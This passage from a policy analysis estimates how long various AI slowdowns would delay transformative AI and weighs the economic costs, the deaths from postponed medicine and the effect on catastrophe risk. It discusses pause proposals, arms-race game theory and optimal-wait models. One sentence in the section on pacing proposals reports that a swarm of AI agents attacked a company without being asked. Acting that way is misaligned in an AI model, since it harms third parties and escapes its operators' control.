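The default must also include any slowing that would happen anyway. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies would wait 14 days before using each new model in research regardless of the law, a law that requires a 60-day wait adds only 46 days.

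### From computing power to months

Many policies work by limiting computing power. To estimate how much delay a limit causes, forecasters use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples.

Suppose a policy leaves developers with a fraction 1/F of the effective compute they would otherwise have had, and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. They have to grow by a factor of F to get back to where they would have been. That takes D years, where G to the power D equals F, so

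**D = ln(F) / ln(G)**

If the computing power behind leading models grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. Permanently halving computing power would then delay AI by ln(2)/ln(15) = 0.26 years, or about three months. If hardware growth stops for a year and then resumes at its old rate, computing power ends up at one-fifth of what it would have been, and the delay is ln(5)/ln(15) = 0.59 years, or about seven months. The delay is shorter than the one-year freeze because algorithms keep improving during the freeze.

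Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers from the AI trend-tracking group Epoch AI and their colleagues, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement per year.

| Algorithms improve each year by | Delay from a lasting halving of compute | Delay from a year without hardware growth |
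|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 3-fold | 3.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 5.3-fold | 2.5 months | 5.9 months |

So even a threefold disagreement about algorithms changes the answer by less than half. By the same formula, a subsidy that permanently doubled computing power would bring AI forward by about three months. A government that wanted a year's delay would have to cut effective compute to a fifteenth of its expected level. If hardware growth stopped, effective compute would take about 20 months to fall that far below its expected level.

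All of this assumes steady growth, which METR's estimate contradicts. If progress now runs at twice the assumed pace, developers catch up twice as fast and each delay in the table halves. The policy's timing also matters. If AI itself causes the acceleration, losing computing power beforehand postpones the acceleration too, so developers don't make up the time later. The same loss a year after the acceleration might delay them only half as long.

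The formula leaves out several other effects:

- Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a hardware limit slows algorithms too, and the true delay is longer.
- Companies can move computing power from customers to research. A company that used half its chips for research could lose the other half with no delay at all, though its customers would lose a great deal.
- Transformative AI may depend on something other than effective compute, such as a new idea, better data or permission to use it in hospitals.

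A rule that delays one activity can therefore delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage in which an AI system learns from a vast amount of data. In his model, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

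### Leakage and overhang

The formula gives the delay for the developers a policy covers. Leakage is the part of that delay that disappears because work moves to other firms, countries or methods. The policy can't delay the date when anyone first builds transformative AI by more than the covered developers' lead over the fastest rival outside the policy. If that rival is three months behind and carries on as before, a pause of any length delays the first arrival by at most three months.

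That limit assumes the pause doesn't affect the rival. The rival may gain researchers and investors who leave the paused companies, which would make the delay even shorter. Or it may have been copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' answers, in which case it slows down too. Controls on chip exports and protection against model theft also reduce leakage, although they have drawbacks.

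Overhang is the computing power or methods that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a country bans the use of new chips for AI training for a year, but factories keep making them. When the ban ends, companies quickly install enough of the stockpile to double their computing power. They had lost a factor of 5, so a lasting loss of a factor of 2.5 remains, and the delay shrinks from seven months to ln(2.5)/ln(15) = 0.34 years, or about four months. If a rival abroad was only three months behind, the first arrival moves by three months, so the D to use in weighing the year-long ban is 0.25 years.

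Both corrections also affect other terms. Companies still bear the near-term cost of the full year, even though most of the delay has gone. Less is lost by postponing benefits because the delay is shorter, but the risk may rise. Leakage may let a less careful developer reach transformative AI first. With overhang, a doubling that would normally take about five months happens in a few weeks, so people have less time to notice what has changed.

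Leaky policies can still have an effect, and a three-month delay is still worth three months. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that people worried about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so give no weight to a delay that can't last forever. She also points out that technologies that face regulation or public distaste often slow down by much more than a year or two.

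### The proposals to pace frontier AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it to make AI systems behave as people intend. He had come to this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to.

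His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step would hardly change the date by itself, since evaluators only watch. It matters for timing because it lets companies check whether their rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. Any delay would have to come from the other two steps, which met the most resistance.

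Leaders of rival companies were supportive. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also supportive, but they disagreed about how to do it, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. By early December OpenAI had announced that it would admit at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

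President Trump refused, calling the fears overblown and writing that only China was happy about a slowdown. But China also objected. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from Alberto's newsletter, reports that the Chinese side dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook" and that the newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate while the United States kept advanced chips from it. He sees the chip controls as protecting the lead that makes an American slowdown possible, so he can't easily give them up to win China's agreement.

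Four consumers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a US federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the consumers' paid subscriptions. Slower improvements are a near-term cost that an evaluator should count whether or not the deal was illegal. The suit also affects timing, because companies that fear losing in court may avoid any agreement that would cause a real delay, though a law could remove that obstacle.

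Smaller companies worried that a freeze would entrench the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and told NPR that whoever had the strongest model at the time of a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, made a similar point about computing power and capital. Both work for competitors of the leaders, so they have an interest in saying this, but OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and had just as much interest in holding rivals back.

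A freeze on every company would preserve the leaders' advantage, but if it covered only the leaders, Bellamy's institute could catch up in about six months, and the freeze would then no longer delay progress at the frontier. A rule could instead cover every company above a fixed level of capability and let smaller firms grow up to it, which would protect competition until they reached the limit.

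In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. One of his proposals was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.

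Lifland estimated that such a rule would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he considers generous. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted as an experiment would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, from a model built by people who expect AI to speed up research dramatically. If Naam is right that it won't, withholding a model from research matters less and the delays are shorter.

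So the most concrete proposal would provide less than half of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid falling behind.

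An evaluator can assume that a law passes when she is assessing the law itself, but if a foundation asks whether to fund a campaign for it, she should multiply the delay by the increase in the law's chance of passing. If the campaign raises that chance by 10 percentage points, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months becomes an expected delay of 11 to 15 days.

### The arms-race objection

Trump's reason for refusing, that if one side stops the other wins, is the most common objection to slowing down. Grace replies that this depends on how dangerous the prize is. She starts with a simple two-player arms race. A player gives up one unit to build, and takes the other's ten units if the other doesn't build. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

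She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. The table gives one player's expected result.

| | No chance of catastrophe | 50 percent | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If catastrophe is certain, building is the worse choice even if a rival builds. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, the best choice is to do what the rival does. Building gets you −6 instead of −10 if the rival builds, but −1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both sides can then stay out of the race without a treaty, as long as each trusts the other to do so.

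Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe. Building alone has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building too is better when *p* is below 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player does better by matching the other.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and the lower figure depends heavily on them. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8 percent, while the upper figure stays at 90 percent. The worse we consider extinction to be, the wider the range in which mutual restraint is stable.

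Her more detailed model lets each player divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and is slightly more likely to make bad use of victory. Half of any safety work you do also helps the rival. You do best by putting everything into safety, even though you will certainly lose the race, because making the likely winner halfway safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system.

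This argument's weak point is that players act on the risk they believe in. A president who thinks the fears are overblown will act on the first column of the table and race, even if the true risk is 50 percent. Grace answers that good information can achieve much of what a treaty would, since no government wants to lose power to machines. She may be right, but then the effect on timing depends on how fast leaders change their minds. Her argument also implies little about a country that accepts a 5 percent risk and cares mainly about military advantage.

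Grace also questions who "we" are when people say that we can't slow down because of China. If only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has suggested a negotiated freeze on new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI stays under human control.

Countries have held back valuable technologies for decades. Countries with different cultures have converged on caution about human cloning and genetic modification of people without explicit coordination, even though these technologies might offer a competitive advantage. In the United States, according to Grace, regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But none of these cases involved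 as much investment as AI, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific ones can. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

### Three kinds of pause

How much a slowdown leaks, and what else it changes, depends on who imposes it. Bostrom compares three cases.

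**A leading company uses its lead to pause and take extra precautions while staying ahead.** This needs no regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so the delay is no longer than the lead. Bostrom puts the lead at a few months, with no clear leader. Outside evaluators could confirm such a pause by checking that the company has stopped making its best internal model more capable. Postponing only the public release makes customers wait but doesn't stop the frontier from advancing.

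**A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer, but it can also outlive its purpose, and it may push AI work into the military. Bostrom expects a greater danger of permanence if the ban comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Electricity use at the largest data centres and the number of large training runs would show whether companies are complying. Warning signs include defence exemptions that keep growing and renewals that cite no new evidence. A government could instead allow development once systems meet a safety standard, but it would have to define the standard precisely. (Pauses that depend on test results come up in the section on waiting for evidence.)

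**Countries agree on a prohibition.** A ban with tight verification prevents most leakage and leaves less room for secret military projects. But it could become permanent, because no country would be left to continue development. Regular inspections and a full account of where advanced chips are would show that the ban works. If members turn inspectors away, or countries outside the agreement start buying unusual numbers of chips, the ban is leaking. Bostrom also describes a smaller version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that the biggest centres are idle.

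### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or the push for one, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits. He doesn't say how to detect them, so the table gives a possible sign of each. The last column shows which term of the balance each harm mainly affects: near-term cost (C), delay (D), the fall in catastrophe risk (Δp) or other side effects (S).

| What goes wrong | What would show it | Term |
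|---|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one | Support for another pause falls after the first produces no useful safety results | Δp |
| Bad rules add paperwork without safety | Compliance budgets grow while models do no better in safety tests | C, Δp |
| Work moves abroad or underground | Researchers and chips move to countries without the rules, and strong models appear there | D, Δp |
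| An exemption for national security makes AI more military | Defence projects take over staff and chips, and publication stops | Δp, S |
| Nobody heeds the warnings, nothing happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility | Legislators cite the false alarm when they reject other safety rules | Δp |
| The debate convinces governments that AI is a strategic prize | Military AI budgets rise, and officials give the debate as a reason | D, Δp |
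| Countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating | Unexplained electricity use, refused inspections, threats of retaliation | D, S |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and hostile | Investment falls by more than the halted projects explain, and trade disputes multiply | C, S |
| The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and other dangers | Serious incidents with existing models continue or increase | Δp |
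| Enforcement creates a powerful control apparatus | Agencies use their powers over computing for unrelated purposes | S |
| Hardware and algorithms pile up | Chip stocks grow, and ever smaller machines match the paused models | D, Δp |
| Campaigns become extreme, and opinion polarises | Attacks on laboratories, and votes on AI that split by party | S |
| Companies close ranks against safety researchers | Safety teams lose money, staff and access to models | Δp |
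| A short pause turns into a permanent ban | Repeated extensions with no stated condition for ending | D |

A campaign for a pause can cause several of these harms even if no pause ever begins: loss of credibility, geopolitical competition, polarisation and a backlash from companies. A foundation that funds such a campaign should therefore count those harms in full, but multiply the benefits of a pause by the chance of getting one.

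The events of 2026 only partly fit the list. Trump did treat the call for a slowdown as helping a rival. But the heads of the leading companies, whom Bostrom expected to play down the risk, endorsed the call, and the opposition came from smaller firms. The debate also produced an example of the benefits he mentions, since it gave outside evaluators access to Anthropic even though there was no pause.

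Grace argues that officials don't need to understand AI to slow it down, because obstructing a complicated activity is much easier than helping it. Bostrom fears rules that slow useful applications and do nothing about the real risks. Both can be right about the same law, which would then have a substantial D and a Δp close to zero.

Even an unlikely side effect can change the result. The hypothetical halt in the first section had a net value of $0.8 trillion, assuming that avoiding catastrophe is worth $1,000 trillion. If the halt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a permanent ban, and losing transformative AI forever would be half as bad as a catastrophe, the expected loss is $0.5 trillion and the net value falls to $0.3 trillion. At a chance of 1 in 500, the expected loss is $1 trillion and the halt is no longer worthwhile.

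## Counting near-term losses and postponed benefits

Once the evaluator has an estimate of the delay, she can count what people lose by it. Suppose a one-year halt to new data centres costs builders $200 billion of work, raises the rent on existing chips, knocks $5 trillion off share prices and postpones a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A headline might add all of these together, but they belong in different places:

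- Lost output means goods and services that nobody produces because of the policy. It is a real loss and goes into the near-term cost.
- A transfer moves money from one group to another. If chip rents rise by $1 billion, the owners gain what their customers lose. The total is zero, although it may matter a great deal who pays.
- A fall in asset prices mostly means that investors expect smaller profits. No machine disappears when a share price drops. The missing profits come either from lost or postponed output, which the evaluator counts anyway, or from transfers, so adding the fall would count them twice.
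- Postponed benefits arrive later instead of never. They go into B × D, the yearly value of the benefits times the delay.

### How far the American economy depends on AI

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the previous quarter's rate, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Consumer spending and investment in AI both contributed.

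Estimates of AI's share of recent US economic growth range from about zero to nearly all of it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to technology and software investment (reported in Knightley, 2026, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*). Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for all of 2025 at about zero (reported in Gizmodo, *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*).

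Most of that gap comes from imports. If an American company buys a $4 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $4 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so American GDP doesn't change and Taiwan's rises. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, made this correction for the first nine months of 2025 and found that technology investment accounted for about 20 percent of growth. When they counted what technology industries produced, including services from existing data centres, the share for the first half of the year was about 40 percent.

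Knightley's own figures for the year to mid-2026 show the same pattern. AI accounts for 50 percent of growth on the broadest definition of technology investment, 44 percent if only computers and software count, and 36 percent after subtracting net imports. He settles on about a third. Bloomberg Economics attributes half of the roughly 2 percent growth to AI, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*.

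*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, even claims that AI is holding back US growth, because imported equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026. This calculation subtracts the imports without adding the investment they were part of. Buying a foreign server can leave GDP unchanged, but the purchase can't by itself reduce GDP.

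AI investment's share of growth also differs from the share of the economy that a halt would remove. If AI investment accounts for a third of 2 percent growth and stopped rising for a year, the United States would lose about 0.7 percent of GDP, or $200 billion in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. If the investment stopped altogether, the loss would be larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion. If half of that goes on imports, ending it abruptly would remove about $365 billion of American output, or 1.2 percent of GDP. This estimate is crude, since these companies also build abroad and other companies build in the United States. The loss would also grow with time, because analysts expect the four to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

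### What a slowdown would destroy

Even $365 billion overstates the loss if other projects would use the builders, electricians and power supplies. Some evidence suggests they would. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that some businesses can't get construction workers and that building other than data centres has fallen since early 2025. Knightley also thinks that technology spending has displaced other business investment. But an electrician can't start on a hospital the day after work stops on a data centre, and high interest rates also hold back house building. Some output would be lost for good during the months of adjustment.

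Customers would also lose the services that the missing data centres would have supplied. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and that cloud companies rent one out for $6.6 to $10.1 million a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rack becomes worthless after one year. If a halt prevents its construction, customers lose services worth at least $6.6 million, but society keeps the $4.7 million of labour and materials, provided it can use them elsewhere, so the net loss is at least $1.9 million. Adding the cancelled purchase to the lost services would instead give $11.1 million, nearly six times as much.

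Existing data centres would keep running through a halt on new ones, and companies would keep their models, factories and trained staff. Chips meant for unfinished data centres would lose value in storage, because better chips appear quickly.

Losses measured by share prices can be very large. The companies in the S&P 500 index were worth about $70 trillion at their peak on 6 October 2026. Their value then fell by about $8 trillion in six weeks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (2026). On 23 November they regained about $3 trillion in a day, after the chip designer Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The economy's capacity to produce things can't have changed by nearly that much over a weekend.

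Falling prices cause some real losses because people who feel poorer spend less. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. If the same holds in reverse, an $8 trillion fall reduces spending by about $120 billion in total, which is the figure to examine for lost output. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, but one month is weak evidence, and the sell-off had only begun.

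Debt could make a crash more damaging. Big technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but they now increasingly borrow or sell shares, and the four largest have committed almost $2.4 trillion to leases, energy and similar contracts. If their revenues fell short, lenders might cut credit to everyone else, causing a recession. The evaluator should count only the added risk of recession as a cost of the policy. Suppose a crash would cost $1 trillion of output and has a 40 percent chance of happening anyway. A halt that made the crash certain would raise its probability by 60 percentage points, so the expected cost of the halt would be $0.6 trillion.

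The November sell-off happened without any national halt, which shows why the 40 percent matters. Investors doubted that the spending would pay off, but The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* also lists the election of candidates who want slower data centre construction as a cause. Markets can therefore react to a policy long before a legislature adopts it.

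### How much income a year's delay costs

AI might raise income once by a fixed percentage (a level effect) or make it grow faster every year (a growth effect). A year's delay has very different costs in the two cases.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* gives an example of a level effect. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity there and did nothing elsewhere, total output would rise by 20 percent. If that gain came a year late, an economy that produced $30 trillion last year and grows by 2 percent a year without AI would lose 20 percent of this year's $30.6 trillion, or $6.1 trillion. From next year on, its output would be the same as it would have been without the delay.

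For a growth effect, RAND, a research organisation, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can fully replace them. Growth in the second world is higher by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). In our example, the average would raise growth from 2 to 5.8 percent. A year's delay then costs only $1.1 trillion at first, but the fast growth starts from a lower base, so income in every later year is 3.6 percent lower than it would have been without the delay. The annual loss in dollars therefore grows with the economy.

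In an intermediate case, AI raises the growth rate for ten years and then stops adding to it. The delayed economy also gets ten fast years, starting one year later, and catches up when they end.

| Income lost through a one-year delay, in trillions of dollars | One-off gain of 20% | Growth of 5.8% for ten years | Growth of 5.8% for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
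| Year 10 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Year 20 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Year 30 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Total over 30 years | 6.1 | 15 | 87 |

Discounting at 3 percent reduces the $87 trillion to about $50 trillion. Over an unlimited future, the discounted total is infinite because the loss grows by 5.8 percent a year, faster than the discount rate.

The permanent loss seems smaller when measured in time. The delayed economy reaches each level of income about eight months later than it otherwise would. The lag is eight months rather than twelve because the economy still grows by 2 percent during the delay. The people who lose trillions in year 30 would also be several times richer than we are, so each dollar would matter less to them. We estimate how much less in a later section.

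The choice of column depends on what the evaluator expects from AI. *From AI boom to economic bust* assumes that AI will do little for care work, construction or hospitality, and its sum leaves out any effect on the pace of research. Someone who accepts this has more or less decided that AI won't be transformative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, cites earlier estimates that AI will add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In its own extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. Amodei has predicted growth of 10 to 15 percent.

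The middle column seems the most reasonable starting point for transformative AI, with a longer boost as a test. Energy, land and slow physical experiments would probably limit growth eventually, but nobody knows when. RAND describes its figures as an upper bound because it assumes that autonomous AI is safe and that everyone deploys it successfully. An evaluator who sees a 70 percent chance that both assumptions hold should multiply the loss by 0.7.

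### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, is an upper limit. The evaluator can find the share that a delay causes by multiplying three fractions.

The largest uncertainty is what share of deaths AI could ever prevent. Superintelligence might cure ageing, as Bostrom hopes, and the share could then be very high. If it only produced better drugs for cancer and heart disease, many patients would die of something else a little later. People would still die in wars and road accidents unless AI changed much more than medicine.

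The number of deaths caused by delaying transformative AI also depends on who can get the treatments it helps develop. Many people die today of diseases that cheap drugs already cure. If new medicines reached poor countries decades after they were developed, the delay would cause fewer deaths in its early years, but only because many people there would have gone without the medicines anyway, which is itself bad.

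Delaying AI by a year can lead to more deaths even if the drugs it discovers need years of trials and production. If AI discovers a drug a year later and the trials still take ten years, patients wait eleven years instead of ten, and people die during the eleventh year whom the drug would have saved. People who die this year would have died either way. A fixed wait for trials therefore changes which people die because of the delay, but it doesn't reduce the number, though a discount rate may give their deaths less weight.

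Trials reduce the number only if something other than AI is holding medicine back. Suppose hospitals have no room for new trials for another six months. The trial of a drug that AI discovers today would have to wait until then, so a year's delay to AI would delay the drug by only six months. The same is true if factories can't yet make enough of the drug. A government could also use a pause to expand hospitals' capacity for trials, so that new drugs get through trials faster afterwards.

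The table shows how much the three fractions matter. The numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has good estimates of them.

| For a one-year delay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths that AI could prevent | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of those people whom treatments reach | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Delay to the treatments | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Additional deaths | 1.6 million | 9.3 million | 46 million |
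| Break-even risk reduction, counting people alive today | 0.02 points | 0.11 points | 0.56 points |

The middle estimate is less than a sixth of 62 million, but it is more people than live in Austria. It also leaves out nonfatal illness. Another year without a cure for arthritis or depression is a loss to hundreds of millions of people, so an evaluator who counts only deaths will underestimate the harm of delay.

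### Whether existing systems could fill the gap

All of these calculations treat the year of delay as a year without gains from AI. People who favour slowing down reply that today's systems could provide gains for years while companies hold back the next ones.

The most detailed version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with project head Daniel Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, which would give people time to make AI safe and share out its benefits. The plan keeps the existing hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments find an estimated 98.5 percent of AI chips and move them to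 licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other.

Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Semafor's reporter went further, writing that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today.

Earlier technologies give this some support. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments in the 1970s and 1980s, because businesses first had to adopt the technology and then reorganise their work around it. If AI follows the same path, companies in the 2040s will still be learning to use the models of 2026.

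Evidence from 2026 shows that AI adoption is far from complete. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Europe and Australia, 70 percent of firms used AI, but about 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity. Bank data suggest that only 2 or 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools. Both supporters and opponents of a pause can cite these figures, because the survey doesn't show why most firms report no effect. Firms may not yet have learned to use a powerful tool, in which case they would lose little from a pause. Or the tool may not be good enough yet, in which case a pause would withhold the better models they need.

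The reply also works better for a pause in training than for a halt to data-centre construction. Semafor's reporter says that the gains from current systems depend on more data centres, and Carpinelli and colleagues found that existing ones were running at close to full capacity. A pause in training could free computing power for customers, but a halt to construction would limit the current systems that the reply relies on.

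Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have a good argument against even a pause in training. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise, thinks this spending would probably slow down along with the research, according to NDTV, and existing systems would then spread more slowly. However, a rack of chips pays for itself in about a year, according to Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, so investors may not need the prospect of better models to justify buying one. But AI companies rent many of those racks to develop new models, and rents would fall if they stopped. Nobody knows whether ordinary customers would pay enough to keep construction going.

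Their other answer is that the most valuable gains need systems that don't exist yet. Today's models may help a chemist find a drug, but few people expect them to cure ageing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (White House, 2026) adds an argument from national rivalry. It predicts that generative AI will start a new wave of growth, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race.

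We can test the reply with the growth example. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year during a ten-year delay instead of 5.8 percent, its income at the end would be 31 percent lower than without the delay. If existing and slowly improving systems supplied half of the missing growth, the loss would be 17 percent. These systems could therefore remove nearly half of the cost of Plan A, but the rest would still be very large, and only a large reduction in risk could justify it.

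### Who bears the costs

The people who lose most from a slowdown depend on which loss we look at.

| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Cancelled construction and equipment | Building workers, and makers of chips and servers, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico |
| Missing AI services | Customers, who pay more or go without |
| Lower share prices | Mainly rich households and people with pension savings |
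| Postponed income | Almost everyone, but mostly in later years |
| Postponed medicine | People who are old or ill when the treatments would have arrived |

Shareholders would complain first and loudest. According to Knightley, the top fifth of American households by income hold 72 percent of the country's wealth, while the bottom 60 percent hold 15 percent. So a fall in share prices costs most families little directly, though they may lose their jobs if it causes a recession. Patients who would miss a treatment in 2041 can't complain, because nobody knows who they are.

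Some people would gain from a slowdown. Employers have named AI as the reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 percent of the total counted by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, though they may exaggerate AI's role because doing so pleases investors. A slowdown might let some of the affected workers keep their jobs for longer. The wages they kept would partly be a transfer from their employers and customers. If they would soon have found other useful work, delaying their move would also reduce output.

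A policy that speeds AI up reverses most of these effects. Shareholders and construction workers gain immediately and patients gain later, while workers whose jobs AI can do have less time to prepare. People living near the new data centres put up with noise, and electricity prices may rise for everyone on the same grid.

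## Estimating what extra time does to the risk of catastrophe

A delay gives researchers time to lower the transition risk, which is the chance that AI's arrival ends in catastrophe. But it also adds background risk from dangers such as nuclear war. Δp is the difference between the reduction in transition risk and the added background risk.

Background risk here covers only catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It excludes ordinary deaths during a delay, which are already counted under postponed benefits.

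### When to stop waiting

The simplest model of this trade-off comes from Binder (2021), whose result Bostrom summarises. Let *h* be the background risk per year, and let *p(t)* be the transition risk if AI arrives after *t* years. Assume that a successful arrival ends the background risk for good. Humanity has to survive first the wait and then the arrival, so its chance of coming through both is

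**Q(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))**

The first factor shrinks as the wait gets longer, and the second grows as safety work lowers p. Differentiating gives

Q′(t) = e^(−ht) × [−p′(t) − h × (1 − p(t))]

Here −p′(t) is the yearly fall in the transition risk. Waiting helps for as long as the expression in square brackets is positive, so the rule is:

**Wait while (yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) is greater than h, and stop when the two are equal.**

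The division by 1 − p reflects that a background catastrophe is a loss to humanity only if the arrival of AI would have gone well. For example, a pandemic that kills everyone in 2035 makes no difference if AI would have killed everyone in 2036.

Suppose the transition risk is 10 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, which is half a percentage point in the first year. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 32 years. By then the transition risk is just under 2 percent, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe from either source has risen from 90 to 95 percent. If background risk is 0.5 percent a year, the best wait is about 2 years and raises that chance only from 90 to 90.1 percent.

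The best wait also depends on the speed of safety progress, though not in the way one might expect.

| Transition risk of 10% falls each year by | Best wait if background risk is 0.1% a year | Best wait if background risk is 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of itself | 10 years | none |
| 2% | 37 years | none |
| 5% | 32 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 22 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 14 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 4 years |

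The longest waits are justified when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worth the exposure, and if it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of what they can do.

A wrong guess about background risk can substantially lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the world waits 32 years because it believes the risk is 0.1 percent a year, and it is really 0.5 percent, that chance drops to about 84 percent, which is worse than not waiting at all. Waiting only 2 years when 32 would have been best is the opposite mistake, and it leaves the chance at about 91 percent instead of 95.

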